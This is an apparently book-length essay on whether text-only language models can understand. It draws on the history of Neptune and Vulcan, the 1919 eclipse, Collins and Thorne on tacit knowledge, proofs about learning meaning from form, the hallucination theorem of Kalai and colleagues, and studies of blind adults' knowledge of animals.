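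The emphasis on criticism comes from Popper, who held in *Towards a Rational Theory of Tradition* (1949) that scientists make myths much as religions do, but that science has a second tradition, "that of critically discussing the myth". People who hand down an ordinary myth expect the next generation to preserve it, whereas scientists also hand down the habit of looking for what is wrong with it. In *Induction and Intuition in Scientific Thought* (1969), Medawar described a scientific account of nature as a story that begins as one about a world that might exist. Scientists criticize and revise the story until it fits the real world as closely as they can manage.

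A more recent version calls the two activities "babble", in which the mind produces many half-formed thoughts, and "prune", in which it discards most of them. People can get better at either, and someone who prunes strictly but babbles poorly ends up with nothing to say.

A sceptic can fairly object that the complaint contained the word "only". A program that invents explanations and never checks them lacks the half of science that matters most on this view. Defenders have to accept this, so their argument does not support the claim that an unchecked language model understands what it writes. It does remove one reason for thinking that no such system ever could, because if the problem is missing checks, someone might add them. Whether the resulting system would understand anything is a separate question.

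Passing checks isn't enough for understanding either. Medawar described guessing and correcting as an ordinary case of feedback, in which the results of an action control what happens next, but a thermostat uses feedback too. LOOK-UP, the table of measured falling distances, could pass many tests without containing any general relation between time and distance.

### Rules for choosing between stories

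Bickmore and Grandy (2014) wrote *Science as Storytelling* for college students who thought of science as "just the facts". They define science as a modern art of creating stories that explain what people observe in nature and may help predict or control it. They chose the word "stories" to stress that explanations are not themselves facts. They admit that their definition includes astrology, since astrologers also observe, explain and predict.

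To exclude astrology from science, they add seven rules. An earlier version by Bickmore and Grandy (2005) had six, without the rule on reproducibility. The seven rules were not written with language models in mind, but they differ in how far someone could apply them using text alone, as the last column suggests.

| Rule | What it asks for | Is text enough to apply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Observations that other people could make too | No, someone has to look again |
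| Predictive power | Predictions that go beyond the original observations | Enough to derive a prediction, but not to test it |
| Improvement | Endless re-evaluation, in search of more useful stories | Partly |
| Naturalism | No appeal to the supernatural | Yes |
| Uniformitarianism | The same natural laws in the past as today | Yes |
| Simplicity | Confidence that people can understand nature | This is an assumption, not a test |
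| Harmony | No needless conflict with established explanations | Yes, if the text records them |

A false story can satisfy every rule in the table that can be applied using text alone. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin suggested that the Sun was a ball of hot liquid, formed from colliding meteorites, and had been losing heat for at most 100 million years. The story appealed only to natural causes and fitted the physics of the day. But sunlight does not look like the light of molten meteorites, and life on Earth turned out to be much older than 100 million years, so the story was wrong. Bickmore and Grandy still count it as scientific because it led to predictions that were not used to create it.

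### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s, the planet Uranus was not where astronomers' calculations put it. Those calculations combined Newton's law of gravity, *N*, with a list of the bodies pulling on Uranus, *P*. Together they implied an orbit, *O*, that didn't match what astronomers saw:

$$(N \land P) \Rightarrow O, \qquad \neg O, \qquad \text{so} \quad \neg(N \land P)$$

Logic shows only that the law, the list and the observations can't all be right, not which of them is wrong. According to *Towards Strong AI* (2024), the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier and the English mathematician John Couch Adams probably found an unseen planet more plausible than the alternatives, including observational error. Each independently calculated where the planet should be.

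On 18 September 1846, as *That Star Is Not on the Map* (2021) recounts, Le Verrier wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory and asked him to look. Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest found Neptune on the night the letter arrived. Laskar (2017), in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*, gives the predicted position as 326°32′ around the sky and the observed one as 327°24′. The gap is 52 arcminutes, or less than one degree. A random guess around the full circle would come that close only about once in 200 tries:

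$$\frac{2 \times 52}{360 \times 60} \approx \frac{1}{208}$$

Part of the story was wrong. As *Towards Strong AI* notes, both men had relied on the Titius–Bode law, a numerical pattern in the planets' distances from the Sun. It puts the next planet about 39 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. The average distance in Le Verrier's final orbit was about 36 times the Earth's, while Neptune's is 30 times. Galle's observation that night confirmed the planet's direction but did not test its distance.

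Mercury presented a similar problem. The point where it comes closest to the Sun slowly moves around its orbit. Laskar reports that Le Verrier could attribute 526.7 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree) of this movement per century to the known planets. That left 38 arcseconds per century unexplained, which would take more than 9,000 years to add up to one degree. According to Krajnović (2016) in *The contrivance of Neptune*, Le Verrier was unwilling to give up Newtonian gravity and proposed another unseen planet, or a belt of smaller bodies, inside Mercury's orbit.

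The second story sounded as good as the first. It came from the same expert, used the same law and had Neptune as a precedent. Le Verrier also had a good record with Mercury. In 1845, his prediction of when Mercury would cross the face of the Sun was 18 seconds out, compared with 77 seconds for the Berlin tables.

At first, observation seemed to support this story too. In December 1859, a country doctor named Edmond Lescarbault wrote to Le Verrier that he had seen a small black dot cross the Sun that March. Le Verrier questioned him in person and announced the discovery of the planet Vulcan, which supposedly orbited the Sun every 19 days and 17 hours. But the astronomer Emmanuel Liais said he had been watching the Sun from Brazil at the same moment, with a more powerful telescope, and had seen nothing. Le Verrier predicted further crossings, and when they did not happen he revised his calculation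 of the orbit. Two experienced astronomers reported seeing such a planet during the eclipse of 1878, but a critic argued that they had mistaken known stars for it.

Photographs from eclipses in 1901, 1905 and 1908 then persuaded most astronomers that no such planet existed. According to *A Search for Vulcanoids with the STEREO Heliospheric Imager* (2013), the tightest early limit came from photographs astronomers took of the 1922 eclipse to test general relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity.

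In 1915, Einstein had already explained Mercury's motion without a new planet. In general relativity, the closest point of an orbit advances on each circuit by an extra angle of

$$\Delta\phi = \frac{6\pi G M}{c^2 a (1 - e^2)}$$

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the mass of the Sun, *c* the speed of light, *a* half the length of the orbit's long axis and *e* a measure of how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury this gives about 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds. Will (2014), in *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light*, gives 43 as the modern value of the gap that Le Verrier had found. The formula has no number in it that Einstein could adjust to fit Mercury, whereas Le Verrier could adjust Vulcan's mass and orbit.

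Observers confirmed the story about Neptune in one night but took about half a century to reject the one about Vulcan. A language model trained on everything in print in early 1860 could reasonably have described Vulcan as a new planet, because the leading authority on planetary orbits had just announced it.

### What a good guesser already knows

A hypothesis has to be an informed guess. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10⁹⁴ different strings of 20 tokens, and nearly all of them are nonsense. No checker could work through enough of them to find a useful one by luck. Le Verrier needed only a few attempts because he knew how planets pull on one another.

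A little probability shows how much a good guesser contributes. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed story is true, *s* the chance that a true story passes the check, and *f* the chance that a false one does. Then the chance that a story is true, given that it passed, is

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose that one story in 200 is true, and that a check passes 95% of true stories and 5% of false ones. Only about 9% of the stories that pass are true. If the check becomes fifty times stricter on false stories, passing only one in a thousand, that share rises to 83%. It also rises to 83% if the check stays the same but the guesser improves, so that one story in five is true.

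This is a problem for anyone who thinks that all the knowledge in science is in the checking, but it may help defenders of language models. If a model's guesses are often good, something in the model must make them good, even before anyone checks a particular guess. A sceptic can reply that the model owes this to people who did the checking earlier and wrote down what survived. That may well be true, but it is also true of a physics student, who starts with Newton's laws and doesn't have to work through the theories they replaced.

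Rejecting bad ideas can also improve the ideas people come up with, because they gradually stop having the kinds they keep rejecting. Training narrows a language model's guesses in a similar way, but it removes stories that nobody would write, which are not necessarily the false ones.

### Who has to look through the telescope

Astronomers learned that Neptune exists and Vulcan does not by looking at the sky, which tied the word "planet" to a point of light they could see. This is grounding, so the story view still faces the grounding problem, at least for stories about the physical world. A program that checks its sentences only against other sentences can catch contradictions, but the story of Vulcan did not contain any.

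A defender can answer that one party can propose an explanation and another can test it. In Krajnović's account, Le Verrier found Neptune "with the point of his pen", while Galle and d'Arrest identified it with a telescope. Few people would deny that, once Le Verrier heard the news from Berlin, he knew the planet existed and understood why Uranus had strayed from its expected path. Similarly, a language model might propose explanations that people or instruments then test. In mathematics, checking may not require observation, because a program can verify each step of a proof.

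Like the uranium example, Le Verrier's case doesn't show that a system could rely on other people's observations for everything, because he had seen other planets and had handled falling objects all his life.

Observations can also be wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that, for Popper, one true report of a black swan refutes "all swans are white", while no number of white swans can prove it. But Popper later stressed that such a report may be false, as Lescarbault's evidently was. Popper told scientists not to give up a theory "before you have critically examined your criticism". On this view, the result of a check is itself a claim that others can test.

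### When the checkers have a favourite

People who check a story may also want it to be true. The best-known case is the eclipse of 1919. Einstein's theory implied that the Sun's gravity would bend starlight by about 1.75 arcseconds at the Sun's edge, while Newton's implied half as much. Two British teams, one on the island of Príncipe and the other at Sobral in Brazil, photographed stars around the eclipsed Sun and compared their positions with those in photographs of the same stars taken at night.

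| Telescope | Photographs | Bending at the Sun's edge, in arcseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Príncipe | 2 | 1.60 ± 0.31 |
| Sobral, 4-inch | 7 | 1.98 ± 0.12 |
| Sobral, astrographic | 18 | 0.86 |

Arthur Eddington, who led the Príncipe team, announced that Einstein was right. He and his colleagues had set aside the 18 astrographic photographs, which matched Newton's prediction almost exactly. They suggested that the Sun had heated a mirror unevenly and distorted the images.

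In *Human Frailty*, a chapter of *The Knowledge Machine*, Strevens sees this as special pleading. The rejected photographs were blurry, but Strevens objects that Eddington gave no reason why blur should push the result towards Newton's value. The 4-inch telescope's result was also rather higher than Einstein's theory predicted. Eddington found that theory beautiful. He was also a Quaker and a pacifist, and hoped to end the hostility between British and German scientists after the First World War. He had powerful allies, and his version of events became the standard one.

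Will gives reasons to think better of Eddington. In 1979, astronomers at the Royal Greenwich Observatory remeasured both sets of Sobral photographs with modern equipment. The 4-inch photographs gave almost the same answer, with smaller errors. The rejected ones now gave 1.55 ± 0.34, which is consistent with Einstein's prediction and about two error margins above Newton's. Will also cites Kennefick, who found no credible evidence that Eddington was biased. But a measurement made sixty years later can't show that Eddington had good enough reasons in 1919. He may have wanted a particular answer and also been right to reject the photographs.

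Later tests, including one led by a doubter, did more to settle the matter. In July 1919, the American astronomers W. W. Campbell and Heber Curtis told a meeting of the Royal Society that photographs from two earlier eclipses showed no bending. In 1923, Campbell wrote that the logic of Eddington's analysis "does not seem entirely clear". Yet when Campbell and Robert Trumpler measured the bending at the 1922 eclipse, they got 1.72 ± 0.11 arcseconds. By 2009, radio telescopes had confirmed Einstein's value to within a few parts in 10,000.

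Bias affects *f*, the chance that a false story passes. If a check passes 5% of false stories, two independent checks both pass a false story only 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025). Two checkers who want the same result are not independent, and may pass a false story almost as often as one checker would. Strevens reports that researchers without industry funding find that new drugs work in about 80% of studies, while researchers funded by the drugs' makers find this almost 100% of the time. More studies funded by the makers would do little to correct that.

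Popper responded to the problem of bias by arguing that scientists as a community correct the errors of individuals. Galileo, for example, defended an argument about the tides until the end of his life, even though it implied one high tide a day and most places have two. Other people pointed out the mistake. Strevens doubts that this answer is enough. The anthropologist Bruno Latour spent two years in a Californian laboratory in the 1970s, where he saw scientists follow strict rules when preparing evidence but settle what it meant by argument, bargaining and gut reaction. Strevens still rejects the conclusion that science is no better than other ways of forming opinions, because that would leave its enormous medical and technological progress unexplained.

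The story view can handle these problems if its defenders specify what counts as checking. Surviving because the judges liked it doesn't make a story much more likely to be true. The same goes for a language model's answer that a rater scored highly because they already believed it.

### What scientists never write down

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, accept that new ideas become science by surviving argument among experts. They object that language models have no access to the early part of that argument. Scientists have too much to read, so they have to decide which ideas deserve a test. Collins and Thorne think these decisions rest on tacit knowledge, which experts pick up mostly by talking in small groups.

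Collins, a sociologist who spent decades among physicists studying gravitational waves, once sent some of them a paper that challenged their whole approach to detecting the waves. Its author was a physics professor, and one reader called it "professionally done", but they all chose to ignore it. They had never heard of the journal or the author, the journal's authors mostly cited one another, and the paper resembled earlier attacks on relativity that physicists no longer took seriously. Something about its style also put them off.

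Tacit knowledge can matter in the workshop too. When one type of gas laser was new, people who built it from a circuit diagram naturally stood the capacitor, a heavy component, on the bench, and the laser did not work. Those who had spent time with a group that owned a working laser mounted the capacitor as that group did, upside down and just above an electrode. This kept one wire short, which turned out to be essential. A builder could copy the arrangement without knowing why it mattered, and the explanation became widely known only later.

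Cosmos Institute's *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?* adds that published articles are cleaned-up accounts written after the research is done. Medawar complained that such articles mislead people about how scientists think. They may mislead a program more if it has learned about science mainly from them.

Some of what the physicists noticed does leave traces in text. Collins and Thorne grant that a model might learn to recognise fringe journals from patterns in the written record. They worry that it would then reject every radical idea, because new ideas have hardly any written support at first. But experts run a similar risk, and one of the physicists volunteered that he might be "missing an unknown Einstein".

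The meaning of "tacit" also matters. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it. This requires internal states that have a syntactic structure, affect behaviour systematically and can be described in terms of meaning. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) contrasts this position with that of Collins and Thorne, and agrees with Collins and Thorne that collective tacit knowledge belongs to communities. Both positions could be right, because a model might have tacit knowledge of grammar or of capital cities and still lack a group of physicists' shared sense of whom to take seriously.

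Collins and Thorne also ran an experiment based on the Monty Hall problem, in which one of three boxes holds a car and the other two hold goats. A contestant picks box A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat. Switching to box B then wins the car two times out of three. In April 2025, Collins and Thorne gave 20 language models a version in which the players are survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 advised switching to B. They then explained the original problem to some people and asked them the same question. All ten whose answers they counted pointed out that a survivor might prefer a goat, in which case keeping box A is better because it has a two-thirds chance of holding one.

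The difference is real, but the comparison has weaknesses. Collins and Thorne received 14 human answers and rejected four as unsuitable, including a bare "yes", which was also the models' answer. Some of the models mentioned the apocalypse and said it made no difference to the logic, which is a reasonable response to a question that looks like a probability puzzle. Other evidence supports their broader point that familiar text can outweigh the details of a question. When someone asked GPT-4o how likely a dead cat put in a box with a nuclear isotope was to be alive a day later, the model answered 50%, as if this were Schrödinger's thought experiment.

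Collins and Thorne also claim that models fail as soon as they meet a kind of question nobody has written about. One of their own examples counts against this. Collins made up a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. They say that how it did so "remains a puzzle". The claim is also too strong for late-2026 systems, since language models working with proof checkers have found proofs nobody had written down.

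They think a model that can handle speech could in principle sit among physicists and learn as Collins did over 45 years. They expect it would still lack something, because it would not have served an apprenticeship in physics as a whole. By their account, Collins has not served one either and can't make all the judgements physicists make, although he has demonstrated that he understands gravitational-wave physics. If that is right, a person can understand a science without being able to tell which new ideas deserve a test, and a model's inability to tell would not show that it understood nothing.

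## What has been proved mathematically about learning from text

The Linear A encyclopaedia shows that patterns in a text are evidence of what its words mean, but not how much a learner could infer from them. A proof can sometimes establish this for every possible learner and text that fit its assumptions. Researchers have proved results about learning which expressions are equal, learning which sentences follow from which, and why a model trained only on true statements still writes false ones.

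### Learning which expressions are equal

Besides the octopus, Bender and Koller imagined a learner that had read all the Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. They argued that it could never learn what the programs do when they run, because the code alone doesn't contain that information. But programmers also write tests. The line `assert x == 3` stops a program if x isn't 3. Programmers mostly expect such lines to pass, so a learner can treat them as true statements about what the code does. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked whether such assertions would be enough.

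The learner gets a lot of help. For any two expressions and any context, it can query whether the expressions have the same value in that context, and the answer is always right. After finitely many queries, it has to store a representation of each expression. A second program, which can't make queries, receives two of these representations and a context, and has to decide whether the expressions have the same value in that context. The learner succeeds only if the second program is never wrong. This is a little like training a language model and then using it with its weights fixed.

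The learner can always succeed if each expression has the same value wherever it appears, a condition they call strong transparency. Sums of whole numbers are like this, since "2+2" is worth 4 on its own and also inside "2+2+5". The proof is a recipe. The learner lists every possible string, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, from shortest to longest, and represents an expression *e* by the position of the first string that equals it:

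$$\mu(e) = \min\{\, i : s_i \text{ has the same value as } e \,\}$$

If the list starts with the empty string and continues with 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, then "2+2" gets the number 6, because "4" is the sixth string. "3+1" also gets 6, and "2+3" gets 7. The search always ends, because *e* itself is somewhere on the list. The second program only has to check whether two numbers match.

The learner now knows which expressions are equal, but not that "4" means four. It would have received the same answers if every numeral named a town instead, provided the same pairs of expressions still referred to the same thing. Newman's objection applies here too, because the answers determine only how the expressions are related, not what they refer to.

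The recipe fails when expressions contain variables. In the programming language Python, `x + 6` is worth 8 after `x = 2` and 11 after `x = 5`, but it has no value on its own, and neither does `x + 7`. The recipe compares expressions outside any context and treats all expressions without a value as equal, so it gives both `x + 6` and `x + 7` the position of the empty string. The second program would then call them equal after `x = 2`, when one is 8 and the other 9. A cleverer learner could store "add 6 to whatever x is" and fill in x later, so variables alone don't make the task impossible. The harder problem arises when a value depends on something that no finite number of questions can determine.

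Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues built a case of this kind from short programs such as:

```
def leq():
    return 7 < M
print(leq())
```

The function `leq()` reports whether 7 is less than M. Other programs in the same language have a different number in place of the 7, but M is always the same hidden number, and it may be infinite. Suppose the learner asks whether `leq()` equals `True` for every number up to 1,000, and the answer is always yes. It would get the same answers whether M were 1,001 or infinite, so it has to store the same representations in both cases. But at 1,001, `leq()` is false if M is 1,001 and true if M is infinite, so the second program, which relies on those representations, must be wrong in one of the cases. Asking more questions only moves the problem to a larger number, so no learner can succeed for every M.

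This result is a weaker objection to learning from text than it may seem. No number of yeses can prove that M is infinite, just as no number of white swans can prove that all swans are white. Someone who ran the programs but couldn't look up M would have the same problem. The result also requires the learner to be perfect for numbers of any size. If the numbers have a known maximum, the learner can find out all it needs about M by halving the range with each question, which takes about 20 questions for a maximum of one million.

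Many English words, such as "it" and "here", refer to different things in different contexts, and what "the dog" refers to can depend on who is standing where as well as on the surrounding words. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues left physical surroundings out of their analysis. They expect natural language to be harder than code but do not claim to have proved it. Their proof that learning can succeed, however, is too optimistic about text, because real writers assert only what they care about and are sometimes wrong.

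Experiments suggest that learning is harder in practice too when meaning depends on context. Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, trained models only on expressions from a simple logical language. When the language was strongly transparent, the models could consistently work out and compare the expressions' values. When the experimenters removed the transparency and kept everything else the same, the models did substantially worse.

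### Learning which sentences follow from which

One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. For example, "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) showed how the probabilities of texts reflect such relations.

The simplest version assumes speakers who choose at random among the true things they could say, with stopping as one of the choices. Suppose that people are equally likely to have no cats, one cat or two, and that the only sentences are "I have a cat" and "I have two cats". Someone with one cat can truthfully say the first or stop, so each has a probability of 1/2. Someone with two cats has three choices, at 1/3 each. Only people with two cats ever write "I have two cats", so the probabilities of what comes next are:

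$$p(\text{two cats, a cat}) = \tfrac13 \times \tfrac13 \times \tfrac13 = \tfrac{1}{27}, \qquad p(\text{two cats, stop}) = \tfrac{1}{27}$$

The two are equal, which is the sign of entailment. In the other order they differ:

$$p(\text{a cat, two cats}) = \tfrac{1}{27}, \qquad p(\text{a cat, stop}) = \tfrac13 \times \tfrac14 + \tfrac{1}{27} = \tfrac{13}{108}$$

Someone with one cat can write "I have a cat" and stop, but can't truthfully add "I have two cats". In general, any situation in which *x* is true and *y* is false adds to the probability that a writer will write *x* and stop, but not to the probability that they will write *x* and then *y*. The two probabilities can be equal only if there is no such situation, which means that *x* entails *y*. A learner could therefore test for entailment using only the probabilities, without any experience of what the sentences describe.

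Real speakers don't pick truths at random. The philosopher Paul Grice held that cooperative speakers try to be informative without saying more than they need to. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen therefore assumed speakers who favour sentences that tell the listener more and take less effort. The condition for *x* to entail *y* becomes:

$$\frac{p(x, y)}{p(x, \text{stop})} = \frac{p(y, y)}{p(y, \text{stop})}$$

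If *y* adds nothing after *x*, people are less likely to say *y* than to stop only because saying it takes effort. Repeating *y* right after itself adds nothing, so the right-hand side measures that effort. For example, if people are a hundred times less likely to repeat "I have a cat" than to stop after saying it once, they should also be a hundred times less likely to add "I have a cat" after "I have two cats" than to stop there.

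According to a published correction, entailment still guarantees that the two sides are equal, but they can also be equal when *y* nearly contradicts *x*, as "I won the jackpot" nearly contradicts "I bought one lottery ticket". The formula averages over situations, so a few in which *y* would be very informative can offset the many in which it would be false.

The proof also assumes an ideal model that knows the exact probability of every text. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimated how much text a learner would need if it only counted sentences. For sentences of four words, it would need about 10¹⁰ training sentences, roughly as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3. For ten words, it would need about 10¹⁷, ten million times as many. Language models generalise instead of counting, so they may need far less. But people hardly ever write the same sentence twice in a row, so training does little to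 make a model's probability for "*y*, *y*" accurate.

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on models from GPT-2 to Llama 2. In four general collections of sentence pairs, the scores distinguished entailed sentences from others well above chance. They usually did this better in models that were better at predicting text. According to the theory, redundancy should make an entailed sentence less likely, but the models gave it a higher probability. The direction the theory predicts worked better for some kinds of sentence, such as those that depended on "and" or "or".

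One reason may be that people repeat themselves more than the theory allows. Merrill, Wu and colleagues looked for sentences that the five sentences before them already entailed. These made up 0.24% of the sentences they sampled from Wikipedia and 1.88% of those from one collection of news articles. They estimated that speakers who avoid redundancy should produce at most about 0.005%. Many were plain repetitions, as when a restaurant customer complained about a lemon in a beer and then added "Not an orange- a lemon." Others were summaries or conclusions, like a review that listed the faults of some oysters and ended by calling them disappointing. The theory could allow for this by assuming that an explanation makes its conclusion easier to take in, but this doesn't yet predict which sentences follow the original rule.

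Real models' probabilities do carry information about entailment, but the experimenters needed sentence pairs already labelled as entailed or not to find out which way to read it. The test in the theorem was supposed to work without labels. An entailed sentence also tends to share words and a topic with the one before it, which could raise its probability even if the model doesn't track what follows from what. The experimenters' baseline for such shortcuts used only length.

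A more general theorem by Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen probably still holds despite the reversal. Under this theorem, an ideal model's probabilities contain information about any relation of meaning, as long as a difference in that relation would make some text more or less likely. Hardly anyone would deny that human speech meets this condition. But the theorem gives no method for extracting the information, and there may not be a computable one.

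Even perfect knowledge of entailment would not connect words to things. "Vulcan orbits the Sun every 19 days" entails "Vulcan orbits the Sun", and a learner could have discovered this from astronomers' writing in 1860, even though Vulcan did not exist. Entailments can be learned from writers who are honestly mistaken, because someone who wrongly believes the first sentence normally believes the second too. For the same reason, the entailments don't reveal which beliefs are mistaken. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, compare a language to a codebook that a community maintains. On their account, a text-only model can recover how the entries relate to one another, but can only infer each entry's content from its neighbours.

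The same words can express different intentions. "It's cold in here" may be a remark or a request to close the window. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) concerns what any system could infer about intended meanings from the distribution of text, however much text it had. The paper also points out that training on human feedback adds information about whether communication succeeded, which raw text doesn't contain.

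### Why true text can still produce falsehoods

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Errors in the training text can cause hallucinations, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models would hallucinate even if all their training text were true. Their proof relates how often a model writes false statements to how often it fails to recognise them.

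They divide plausible statements into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. They then turn the model into a judge. It accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. Half of the judge's test consists of valid statements, which appear as often as they do in the language, and half of errors picked at random. The result is:

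$$\text{generation error} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{judging error} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model produces statements the judge accepts and how often such statements occur in the language.

Suppose a language consists of statements of 100 people's birthdays, and the true statements are all equally common. There are 100 true statements and 100 × 364 = 36,400 false ones. The training text includes 80 of the true statements. A well-calibrated model gives each of those 80 its correct probability of 1/100, and spreads the remaining 20% evenly across the other 20 people and all 365 possible dates for each.

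| Statements | Number | Probability of each | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, in the training text | 80 | 1/100 | Accepts |
| True, not in the training text | 20 | 0.2/7,300 | Rejects |
| False, about the 20 unmentioned people | 7,280 | 0.2/7,300 | Rejects |
| False, about the other 80 people | 29,120 | 0 | Rejects |

The threshold is 1/36,400, and 0.2/7,300 is just below it. The judge's only mistake is to reject the 20 true statements, which make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so the judging error is 10%. The model is perfectly calibrated at this threshold, so δ is zero. By the theorem, at least 2 × 10% − 100/36,400, or 19.7%, of what the model writes must be false. The actual figure is 19.9%, because a guess about an unmentioned person is wrong 364 times out of 365.

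The proof separately considers the judge's two kinds of mistake, accepting errors and rejecting valid statements. The model writes each accepted error with probability at least 1/|*E*|, but that error makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, so it counts at least twice as much in generation as in judging. For the second kind, a calibrated model gives rejected statements about as much total probability as they have in the language. Each valid one gets at most 1/|*E*|, so valid statements account for little of this total and most of it goes to errors.

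Outside a made-up example, nobody knows how many facts are missing from the training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate the number from the facts that appear only once, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next sighting will be of a new species. In the same way, the more facts appear only once in training, the more are likely to have never appeared. The model has to guess those missing facts, even if it has memorized every fact it saw once.

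Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already proved a bound of this kind. The later version allows for questions, and for training text in which people sometimes answer "I don't know". Let *s* be the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number *N* of training examples. If the answers follow no pattern, as with birthdays, then with a probability of at least 99%:

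$$\text{generation error} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

If *s* is 20% and δ is zero, this means the error rate is at least 7.7% for a million training examples and at least 18.0% for a hundred million. The usual summary, that a model will get at least 20% wrong if 20% of the facts appeared only once, is accurate only for very large amounts of text.

The bound applies to arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which can't be inferred from anything else about a person. By contrast, a model whose training text doesn't include what polar bears eat might infer it from their teeth and habitat. Models can also make mistakes about things that follow a pattern, if they are too simple to capture it. Kalai and colleagues consider a model that uses only the last two words to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with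 "her mind" or "his mind". Both sentences end in "out of", so the model must respond to them in the same way and will be wrong at least half the time. Modern models can also use the word "She", so this source of error has shrunk as models have improved, but they still can't infer a birthday missing from their training text.

A program that looks up a fixed list of answers and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates, so Kalai and colleagues reject some writers' conclusion that hallucination is inevitable. Such a program is badly calibrated, though, and training on text pushes a model toward good calibration, because if δ (the calibration error) were large, scaling the probabilities of all the statements the judge accepts up or down would reduce the training penalty. A model that fits its text closely also outputs "I don't know" about as often as the text does, and that rate reflects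 what the writers didn't know rather than what the model doesn't know.

Later training can change this. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before such training and less so afterwards. Later training can also encourage guessing. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing someone's birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues suggest telling models in advance that they will lose points for wrong answers. If the test deducted nine points for a wrong answer, a model that was 80% sure would have an expected score of −1 if it answered (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it would do better to say "I don't know".

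The theorem does not explain what makes a statement valid. *Innovation* (2026) notes that in Kalai and Vempala's original framework, a fact is anything that could appear in the kind of text the model learned from. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. By this standard, a model trained on astronomy up to early 1846 would have been hallucinating if it had announced the discovery of Neptune, while one trained on newspapers from 1860 would have been stating a fact if it had reported the discovery of Vulcan, a planet that doesn't exist. In the 2025 version, "valid" can mean true, but the proof then assumes that the training text has no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect the errors in real text to make models err more often than their bound requires.

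The inequality also runs in only one direction. A model that judges badly must write falsehoods, but a model may also write them even if it judges well. In the birthday example, the judge accepts none of the 36,400 false statements, although a fifth of what the model writes is false. Anyone who kept only the statements the judge accepted would have 80 true birthdays and no false ones, but would lose 20 true ones that the model could only have guessed. The example is unusually tidy because each birthday can be stated in only one way. In ordinary language, a true statement can be improbable because of its wording, so a low probability is a much less reliable sign that the model is guessing.

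## What studies of people show about second-hand knowledge and unchecked stories

Proofs about learning from text describe idealised learners, but psychologists have studied real people who learn about some things only through language. Someone born blind, for example, can find out that polar bears are white only from what others say or write. If blind people can learn about colour this way, never having perceived something doesn't rule out knowing about it. Psychologists have also studied how people give fluent explanations without access to the causes of what they are explaining, which sceptics complain that language models do.

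### What blind people know about how animals look

In the seventeenth century, John Locke argued that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. Someone who had learned that marigolds are yellow might use the word "yellow" correctly and still think it described the flower's texture. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) used a series of tasks about common animals to compare 20 adults blind from birth with 20 sighted adults of similar age and education, and with another 35 sighted people who took part online. The blind participants read the animals' names in Braille and the sighted ones read them in print.

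When participants ranked animals by size, the average rankings of the blind and sighted groups were nearly identical, but individuals differed more. Sighted people tested in the laboratory agreed with the online group's ranking 81% of the time, and blind people 50%. Both groups put elephants and rhinos above bears and cows, but only the sighted consistently put bears above cows.

Participants also sorted 30 animals into piles separately by shape, skin texture and colour. The table gives correlations between the sortings, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. The last column is an index of how easily sighted people could describe their piles. It is higher when they used few words and chose the same ones.

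| Sorted by | Blind group with sighted group | Average sighted person with sighted group | Average blind person with sighted group | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

Sighted people grouped polar bears, sheep and swans together as white animals, and pigs and flamingos as pink ones. The blind participants did not sort the animals into these groups.

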